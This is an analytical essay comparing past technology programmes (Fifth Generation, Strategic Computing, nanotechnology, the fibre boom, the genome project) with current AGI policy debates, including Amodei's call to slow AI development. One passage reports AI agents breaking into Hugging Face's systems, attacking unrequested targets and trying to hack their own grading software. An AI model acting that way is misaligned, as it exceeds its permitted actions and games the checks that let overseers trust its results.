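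Japan spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on the Fifth Generation Computer project and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he expected it might become enormous. He also praised the large speed gains the project had demonstrated by running many processors at once. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers admired the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Tick knew the project well but was not a detached judge, because he had worked at ICOT, its research institute, and remembered it fondly.

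Whether the project failed depends partly on what it had promised. Bibel thought the public had mistaken a distant vision for the project's targets. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the government meant to fund basic research that would benefit everyone, and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. If they are right, the United States was competing against a commercial plan that didn't exist. Even as research, though, the project made a poor bet on logic programming, which is now a specialist tool. The AI systems of 2026 descend mainly from neural networks.

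DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Its managers promised machines that would see, hear, speak and think like a person. To win over the armed services, they also promised an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, as *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology describes.

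Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, give the programme's cost as $1,000,417,775.68. The figure is less exact than it looks, because the accounts DARPA released don't make clear whether they list money committed or spent. It is still more than twice what Japan spent.

The programme never produced machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant and the robotic vehicle, and computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) fell well short of the plan. But speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their goals, and the Navy used two planning systems from the programme. People involved said that logistics software called DART saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman report that claim without confirming it.

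Some of the most durable results did not involve machine intelligence. DARPA paid for MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured, and it paid for work on computers with many processors that companies later sold. By the end of the 1980s its managers had quietly replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a much more measurable one, building a computer that could do a trillion operations a second. The wider government programme for fast computing took over that goal and reached it.

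Nobody in Congress asked what had happened to the promised intelligent machines. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme but withdrew its support before they finished. According to Roland, an office director reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a formal review after any programme on this scale.

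America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during those ten years. The programme was only partly responsible, because American companies were also investing heavily and Japan had backed the wrong approach. Japanese industry did well with expert systems that had little to do with the Fifth Generation. One company, Sekisui, estimated that these systems saved it about $8 million a year, according to a Stanford University News Service report on the findings of an American panel chaired by Feigenbaum.

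### How researchers learned to live with hype

Britain responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with the Alvey programme, whose managers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because of the Lighthill report and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. One AI researcher told Galanos that researchers in the field hated the name, "but we still took the money". Lighthill approved of the plan because it was tied to the needs of industry. In Japan, the word for AI became so unwelcome after the Fifth Generation that researchers drew criticism for using it between 1997 and 2002.

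By the time Galanos interviewed specialists between 2017 and 2019, the pressure had reversed. An engineer who used machine learning in construction said reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it wasn't AI. A robotics researcher whom Galanos calls Dalia Virtualia described a colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. The team told him to leave out speech recognition, which did not yet work on children's voices, but the reviewers, who were social scientists, wanted him to promise it anyway.

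Several of the specialists exaggerated even though they disliked doing so. One said that project grants reward promises and so produce "better promises", and that funding should depend on what an institution has already achieved. Another said that the experts who advise research councils on what to fund are then best placed to win the grants. An oceanographer saw a benefit, since enthusiasm for machine learning was bringing in money for basic research that no company would have funded. A veteran of the Alvey programme defended the bold forecasts of AI's founders as "motivational statements", meant to attract people to the work, but worried that politicians would take them as predictions.

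These are the recollections of 25 people in one country, most of whom worked in universities, so they are a better guide to academic grants than to corporate investment. They suggest that overpromising can persist without much dishonesty. A cautious applicant who loses to someone who promised more has a reason to promise more next time, whatever either of them believes. The interviewees were less reliable about the future. Some thought another AI winter was possible, or that delays to driverless cars would slow the field, but investment in AI has since grown enormously.

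### Nanotechnology without the molecular machines

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous. It described "assemblers", machines smaller than a cell that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in place one at a time. They could make goods almost free or, if they escaped control, consume the living world. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper warned about these machines.

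President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the Library of Congress, and tests that would find a tumour when only a few cells across. He warned that some of these goals could take 20 years or more. None of the goals required an assembler, although a government brochure had promoted the field with the phrase "shaping the world atom by atom", which sounds much like Drexler's own language.

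As the money arrived, the scientists who received it distanced themselves from Drexler. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his design didn't use such fingers, and pointed out that living cells already build complicated molecules with their own machinery. The two published their last exchange in December 2003.

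That month President George W. Bush signed a law that made the initiative permanent. An earlier House version had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's idea, but the final law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already doing. In 2006, the National Research Council's reviewers reported that nobody could yet reliably predict how well Drexler's kind of manufacturing might work, and suggested funding experiments to find out. The agencies' money went overwhelmingly to materials, electronics, medicine and instruments.

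U.S. federal agencies spent about $464 million on nanotechnology in 2001 and have reported more than $40 billion since. These totals overstate how much the National Nanotechnology Initiative added to research spending, because it has no budget of its own. Each agency counts the research it considers nanotechnology, and it would have funded some of that work under another name. The money did pay for shared laboratories where universities and small companies can use equipment they could not afford to buy themselves.

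It is harder to say whether the initiative produced the promised economic benefits. Officials forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. Market researchers later reported that sales had passed that mark, but they counted the full price of products in which the nanoscale part might be a thin coating or one component. The target was easy to hit because nanotechnology was defined loosely, and a loose definition of AGI likewise makes it easy to announce that AGI has arrived.

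Drexler's vision probably helped the initiative by making the subject exciting, though chipmakers and materials scientists had given officials many other reasons to fund it. Most of the money went to useful research, but the initiative did not produce the assemblers that a voter might have expected, and a scientist who wanted to test whether assemblers could work would not have got funding.

### The fibre that went dark

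Private companies funded the fibre boom of the late 1990s, but the US government helped. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. They justified this with a claim, traced to the internet provider UUNET, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a 1998 report, just as the European Commission later lent its authority to AI executives' forecasts.

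Internet traffic did double about every 100 days for a brief period in 1995 and 1996. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman of AT&T's research laboratory showed that it was doubling only about once a year by the time the Commerce Department published the claim. Over four years, traffic grows 16-fold if it doubles annually and about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, so anyone who planned for the faster rate was going to build far too much.

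In the five years after the Act, telecoms companies spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, on cables, switches and wireless networks. Engineers made the glut worse by finding ways to send many colours of light down one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. In 2002 less than 5% of fibre was in use, according to industry estimates. Global Crossing, which had more than $12 billion of debt, went bankrupt that January, and a Singaporean company later bought most of it for $250 million. WorldCom, UUNET's owner, went bankrupt in July after admitting to a huge accounting fraud.

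The cables remained usable after the companies that built them went bankrupt. New owners who had bought them for a fraction of the original cost could offer cheap capacity, and online video and cloud computing eventually used much of it. The bubble may have been worth it for internet users, but the people who paid for the cables mostly didn't benefit, and neither did the workers who lost their jobs or pensions. Congress responded to the collapses of Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts but did not address official reports that repeat a company's forecast.

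### The genome arrived early and the medicine late

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. An international group of laboratories, led by the US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy, announced in April 2003 that it had finished, two years early and at a cost to American taxpayers of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The finished sequence covered about 92% of the genome, because the technology of the time could not read some highly repetitive stretches. Researchers completed those in 2022.

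The Human Genome Project's managers broke the job into parts that anyone could check. They began with maps and the genomes of simpler organisms, such as yeast and a small worm, and ran pilot projects before paying for human sequencing at full scale. They set a maximum error rate of one letter in 10,000. In 1996 the laboratories agreed to publish new sequences within a day, so scientists could use the results years before the project ended.

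The medical promises made for the Human Genome Project had no such tests. When President Clinton announced a draft of the genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the American project, forecast a complete transformation of medicine in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Ten years later, Collins acknowledged that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Common illnesses such as heart disease turned out to involve hundreds of genes, most with tiny effects, and drugs still had to go through years of trials.

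Medicine has since moved in the direction Collins described, though the complete transformation has not happened. Doctors now choose many cancer drugs by reading a tumour's genes. In December 2023 American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. It relies on a genetic switch that researchers had found by comparing many people's genomes. The cost of reading one genome has fallen from around $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genes, a problem the project had paid scholars to study from the start.

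### What separated useful results from waste

| Project | Main promise | Money | Delivered | Still useful afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | About $417 million, public | Parallel prototypes, no competitive product | Trained engineers, research on parallel computing |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence | About $1 billion, public | Speech and planning software, fast computers | The chip-making service, planning tools |
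| Nanotechnology initiative, from 2001 | Stronger materials, tiny memories, early cancer tests | Over $40 billion, public | Many separate advances, no assemblers | Shared laboratories |
| US telecoms boom, 1996–2001 | Capacity for explosive traffic growth | Over $500 billion, private | Far more fibre than anyone needed | The cables |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | A full sequence, then new medicine | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, public | Most of the sequence, two years early | Open data, cheap sequencing |

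A milestone is useful if it measures what a project's success depends on. The genome project's error rate did, because a sequence full of mistakes would have been useless. Fibre companies could prove how many miles of cable they had laid, but their survival depended on how much traffic customers would pay for. Gigawatts of data-centre capacity likewise measure what has been built rather than what customers will pay for. Strategic Computing's original goal, machine intelligence, had no agreed test, so its managers could drop it without anyone being able to say exactly when they had failed.

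Paying in stages limits the loss when a forecast is wrong. Stephen Squires, who ran much of Strategic Computing's hardware work, started new ideas on small budgets and increased the funding only as the designs proved scalable. Roland and Shiman consider this arguably the most successful of at least eight attempts to manage the programme. Squires still favoured the wrong company, Thinking Machines, which was one of the two suppliers that gained most from DARPA's purchases. It filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and government auditors complained that the software for the kind of machine it made was still too primitive. The fibre companies, by contrast, borrowed most of the money before they knew how fast traffic was growing.

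Assets with other uses can keep some of their value when a technology programme fails. Fibre carries any kind of data and lasts for decades, and a shared laboratory is useful whichever theory of nanotechnology proves right. The Fifth Generation's machines were built around one style of programming, so they lost most of their value when the rest of the world chose another. DARPA made a similar mistake when it bought researchers special computers for the AI language LISP just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. In an AI data centre, the building and the power line are more like fibre, while the chips age much faster. People are the most adaptable asset, and McCorduck thought the Fifth Generation's main achievement was training young scientists.

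### How far the comparison goes

Five projects are too few to show which of these features mattered most. The genome project combined clear milestones, staged money and reusable results, but it also had an easier problem. Its leaders knew that the genome existed and that machines could read short pieces of it, whereas nobody in 1983 knew what machine intelligence would require. A project with a clear method is easier to divide into milestones, so good management may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

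Histories of hype also over-represent famous failures, because a billion-dollar disappointment makes a better story than a research programme that quietly worked. DARPA funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, before it tried to build thinking machines. Government ambition would look wiser if the list of cases included the ARPANET and the Apollo programme, though it might look worse if the list included every forgotten grant.

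AI in 2026 differs most from the earlier AI projects in what it can already do. After ten years, the Fifth Generation project had had almost no economic effect. Today's AI systems have an enormous number of users, do a growing share of paid freelance work to a professional standard, and contribute to cloud businesses that take in more than $100 billion a quarter. It is hard to imagine a collapse now like the one at Edinburgh, where a single critical report could persuade the main funder to stop.

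The fibre companies, however, failed despite real demand. Internet traffic was doubling every year at the time, but they had borrowed so much that they needed it to grow much faster.

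## Is it too early to make policy for AGI?

People who call AGI policy premature mean that a government has committed money or passed laws based on a forecast before the evidence justifies it. The amount of evidence needed depends on whether the government is subsidising AGI, restricting it or preparing for it, because the harm from being wrong differs in each case.

Subsidies are usually the largest expense and the hardest to recover. A state can stop supporting a data centre, but it won't get back the tax it has already waived, and the companies and towns that rely on the money will lobby for more. A restriction costs the treasury very little, but it harms people who would have benefited from the technology sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. A rule that delayed such a cure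 would lead to deaths that repealing the rule could not undo.

Preparing for AGI by testing models, collecting incident reports, training officials and drawing up plans costs relatively little. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, roughly what the four largest hyperscalers now spend on capital in an hour and a half. If AGI never comes, the government will have lost a small sum but will still employ some people who understand AI.

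Governments can also design restrictions that are easy to relax. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, the next year, scientists replaced the pause with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines, then loosened them from the late 1970s as the feared accidents did not happen. The biologists had an easier task than AI regulators, though, because their field was small and little commercial money was at stake.

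### Is there anything to make policy about?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) that AGI is an illusion, and attributes the idea to three fallacies. The first is that machine intelligence can become general without limit. The second is anthropomorphism, the assumption that a computer will have its own goals and want to survive. The third is that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited physical power, although even a highly capable program needs electricity, equipment and usually people to carry out its plans.

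Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Tech Policy Press, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think the term also helps technology executives avoid accountability for the money they collect, and makes a program that predicts words seem able to fill gaps in social services or solve climate change. The AI Now Institute argues that companies selling earlier technical fixes for social problems at least had to show how they would work, whereas promoters of AGI only have to say that it will change everything. Eric Schmidt, for instance, dismissed worries about data-centre emissions by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance.

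Governments can answer much of this criticism by making policy for particular abilities, which doesn't require agreeing on what counts as AGI. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. A rule about how companies must contain such tests would have applied whether or not the agents were generally intelligent. The benefits of AI don't depend on the label either, since a hospital can buy a tool that finds tumours without deciding whether AGI is possible.

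Software can cause this kind of trouble without devotion if its training rewards a high score and its developers fail to block some unintended way of getting one. Mueller would presumably still dislike Amodei's description of those agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", which makes them sound like a cult.

Mueller's point about physical power is more damaging, and it weakens extreme warnings and extreme promises equally. A break-in would have to be followed by many physical steps that no incident has demonstrated before it could kill everyone, and turning a clever hypothesis into a cure requires laboratories, patients and years of trials.

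### How good are the forecasts?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for the field, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) argued that these results give politicians good reason to distrust companies that say AGI is close, and that the public is harmed when policymakers believe the hype.

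The survey supports a narrower conclusion because it asked about a method, not a date. A researcher who expected AGI within five years through a new technique could also have answered "unlikely". However, about 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems.

The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Since the AAAI published it, AI agents have become much better at paid freelance work, as measured by the Remote Labor Index. That should make anyone less confident that AGI is far off, but it doesn't prove wrong the 76% who doubted that scaling alone would be enough. AI companies have made models larger, but they have also changed how they train them and what software they put around them, so the improvement may not come from scaling alone.

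Other surveys show how much the answers depend on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They are almost 70 years apart, so a government that planned a budget around either one would be relying on how the question was worded.

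Grace's team ran another survey of 1,580 researchers in 2024. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. This is compatible with the AAAI result, since people can doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI and still fear what later methods might do. The figures show that the worry is common among people who build AI. They are weaker evidence of how likely disaster is, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make anyone good at forecasting what societies will do with it.

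### From "if" to "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had a different complaint about speculative forecasts. In *If and Then*, a 2007 essay about nanotechnology, he described arguments that begin with something that might happen, then treat it as if it will, and conclude that its consequences demand attention now. Schmidt's remark about the climate has this form. If AGI arrives, it might solve climate change, and therefore we should build the data centres and accept the emissions. This reasoning accepts certain emissions in exchange for a solution that is only possible. Warnings can have the same form, as when someone argues that a superintelligence could disempower humanity and then discusses how to stop it as if it were already being built.

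Nordmann also considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures. Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that refusing to consider speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work. Both seem partly right. It is reasonable to discuss a remote possibility, as long as the conclusions still account for how unlikely it is.

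By autumn 2026 the main argument was over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that futurists have been telling the story of self-improving machines since the 1960s. The age of the idea doesn't make it wrong, but Amodei's evidence comes largely from inside AI companies, which have the most to gain from being believed, even though they also know the most about how fast their models are improving.

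*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the outlook of people who expect superintelligence soon into three claims: AI will automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim has a part about direction and a part about speed and scale, so someone can accept that AI is taking over more of the research without accepting that it will all happen by 2029.

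Governments can prepare for AGI without knowing how fast AI will progress, as long as they are right about the direction. If a government tests models for the ability to do AI research and progress turns out to be slow, it has only started early. But to justify spending hundreds of billions on being first, or banning a whole class of systems, it also needs to be roughly right about the speed, which is what informed people disagree about most.

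### Do warnings about AGI crowd out present harms?

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the "extinction fantasy" distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this common charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about immediate effects such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. All of them then answered questions about how worried they were.

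Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but left them just as worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that more worry about one risk means less about another.

The experiments measured how people answered a survey after reading a few headlines. They can't show what years of coverage would do, or whether legislators behave the same way. Voters can worry about several risks at once, but committees have limited time, and a hearing on extinction can displace one on biased hiring software. Nobody seems to have measured that trade-off well. The American defence act of 2025 suggests it isn't always severe, since neighbouring sections of the law created a committee to plan for AGI and ordered standards for the AI models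 the Pentagon already buys.

Promises of AGI may distract from present harms at least as much as warnings about it do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have blocked many rules against existing harms. Hanna and Bender say in Tech Policy Press that promises of AGI helped motivate the measure. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Salvaggio describes a slower version of the same problem, in which people keep using more energy and postpone difficult decisions in the hope that AGI will make those decisions unnecessary.

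The crowding-out objection is better supported against large subsidies than against speeches about extinction, because money is easier to trace than attention. If a government spends a billion dollars on grants for an AGI programme, it can't spend that money on inspecting the software that decides who gets welfare benefits.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He was worried about self-improvement and about the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

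Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to stop training models altogether.

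Within hours of Dario Amodei's call to slow down, Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him, and Altman said OpenAI, like Anthropic, would let in independent evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the opposite view at a conference in San Francisco, saying "Run as fast as you can" (Guardian report relayed by Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*).

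Critics soon asked who would gain. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants would love to stop competing with each other and be protected from China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sympathetic, agreeing that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has been advertising a potential $30 trillion market. He wants people to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

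Alexander calls the idea of a corporate plot clearly false. He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The second point is true of at least two of them. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

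So the warnings are probably sincere, but the rules could still help the companies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists sincerely wanted people to stay sober, and bootleggers profited from a day without legal competition.

There is evidence that rules can unintentionally help large companies. In *Privacy and market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They also found that the market among those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, partly because Google and Facebook gained share. These were short-run effects in one industry. Lawmakers can also reduce the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 AI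 safety law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Amodei's second step is the most exposed to this objection. Competition law normally forbids leading companies from agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products, and he acknowledges that parts of such an agreement would need government support. He also writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that a rival wouldn't overtake them, but a start-up hoping to do so could read the phrase as a plan to protect their lead. Outside evaluators carry much less of this risk because they make a company easier to inspect and don't keep anyone out of the market.

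Hattiangadi and colleagues replied to Amodei that hyperscaling, the rapid expansion of AI computing, is the greater threat. If they are right, a plan that slowed the improvement of models but let data centres keep multiplying would address the lesser problem. Part of the case against hyperscaling does not depend on a forecast of AGI, because the debt, the electricity bills and the concentration of computing power in a few companies are already visible. It is harder to say whether hyperscaling is the greater threat, because that depends on how likely Amodei's botnet is, and nobody has a well-founded estimate. The two concerns may call for some of the same measures, such as a limit on computing power, which would restrain both.

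In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself, and slow progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei says that by then embedded evaluators had started work with Anthropic and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. Risk assessments, tests and evaluators are preparation, and would be useful even if Newport is right about superintelligence, but the limits on self-improvement and frontier progress are restrictions that need better evidence.

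Amodei's forecasts deserve the same scrutiny whether they are frightening or attractive. He also writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. This forecast and the botnet one are both one executive's judgment, and people who accept either have more reason to value his company. A recent incident supports the botnet forecast, which can be checked by September 2027. The medical forecast can't be checked before 2031, and what the leaders of the Human Genome Project promised in 2000 is a reason to treat its date with caution.

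### Too early, then too late

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why regulators often seem to get the timing wrong. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission on cars that met when they were rare and thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have foreseen traffic jams or suburbs, and once those existed, cities were hard to redesign.

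The dilemma is a reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't justify every early rule. A commission that had acted boldly on its best evidence in the 1900s would have concentrated on dust. Collingridge concluded that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can appear suddenly, so policymakers may have to act before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The report puts more weight on speed than Collingridge did. Car ownership took decades to spread, which gave governments some time to learn.

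Slow institutions make the problem worse. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a law takes three years to pass, a legislature that starts when the danger is obvious will finish three years too late. But the same slowness also counts against legislating early, because a bad law would take years to repeal.

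Amodei himself thinks restrictions can come too early. He believes the six-month pause in training the largest models, which an open letter called for in March 2023, made little sense at the time. Those models couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks even an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the risk.

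What people would learn during a pause is a better test of whether it is premature than any date for AGI. But someone could always use this test to argue for pausing later, since next year's models will be better subjects for research than this year's. A pause in 2023 might also have had benefits unrelated to experiments, such as giving legislators time to act.

### Does a small chance of disaster justify acting?

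Supporters of early action often say that it makes sense to insure against a disaster even when it is unlikely. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Acting is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss that the action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose the disaster is a botnet that does $300 billion of damage, and that spending $200 million on testing and monitoring would prevent a tenth of it. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above about 0.7%. Now suppose a government restricts AI instead, which prevents the whole loss but deprives people of $100 billion of benefits while the restriction lasts. The restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of the disaster is above 33%. These figures are invented, but in general, cheap precautions can be justified on weak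 evidence, while expensive ones need either a high probability of disaster or an enormous loss.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence usually argue that it could kill everyone. Relying on such an enormous loss leads to a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which even a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough loss seems to justify almost any sacrifice. The same reasoning can support opposite policies. A supporter of the "Manhattan Project" for AGI can say that even a small chance of China gaining permanent military dominance justifies spending hundreds of billions, and an opponent of all regulation can say that a small chance of missing a cure for ageing justifies having no rules. We can't use this reasoning to choose between these policies without believable probabilities.

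Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the available estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past extinctions by machines to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds, so the estimates mostly reflect how worried the forecasters are. This is a serious objection to using such an estimate to justify a ban. It is a weaker objection to monitoring, which is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities and produces some of the missing evidence.

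Preparation can also do harm that is easy to miss. An office that exists to watch for AGI has a reason to keep reporting that AGI is close. A rival may see military planning for AGI as the start of a race, whatever the planners intend. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on a sudden runaway improvement. A government that planned only for that event could be unprepared for a slower or less dramatic danger.

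### Everyone governs by an imagined future

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find visions of the future on every side of this dispute, so it does not simply set facts against speculation. They compared one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represented people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critical scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance, bias and the exploitation of workers.

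They asked four questions about each text: what future it describes, who wins and loses, what role science and technology play, and how much people can still change. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, so it wants governments to have an "off switch" that could halt development worldwide. Andreessen expects intelligence, energy and abundance to reinforce one another, and believes more technology can solve any material problem. He sees stagnation as the enemy and blames regulators and pessimists for it. DAIR wants communities harmed by earlier technologies to help design new ones, and to be free to refuse a system even when engineers could build it.

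Critical scholars often accuse the other camps of speculating, but DAIR's researchers also "dare to imagine better futures" of their own. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp's vision narrows the choices policymakers consider. Those who fear extinction push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile.

The comparison is limited because one text can't represent a whole movement. The charge of fatalism also fits DAIR's text poorly, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves find that it presents AI as something people can reshape or reject. MIRI can't be wholly fatalistic either if it asks for an off switch. Amodei doesn't fit any of the camps, because he warns of catastrophe, promises abundance and builds the technology himself.

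Some of these visions are more speculative than others. Researchers can measure bias in software today, while MIRI's central prediction is about a machine that doesn't exist and Andreessen's is about an economy that doesn't exist either. But a policymaker who deals only with present harms is also making a prediction, that nothing much worse will arrive before there is time to respond. That prediction needs evidence as much as the others do.

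### Which objections count against which policies

| Objection | Subsidising AGI | Restricting AGI | Preparing for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is empty | Strong, as nobody can tell when the money has worked | Strong against laws that name AGI, weak against limits on a specific ability | Weak, as planners can study several meanings |
| The forecasts are poor | Strong | Strong against permanent bans, weaker against short pauses | Weak, as uncertainty is a reason to prepare |
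| It crowds out present harms | Strong for money | Untested for legislators' time | Weak if the same staff also test current systems |
| It entrenches companies or delays benefits | Strong, as the biggest firms are best placed to collect | Strong against a pact among leading companies | Fairly weak if small companies are exempt |

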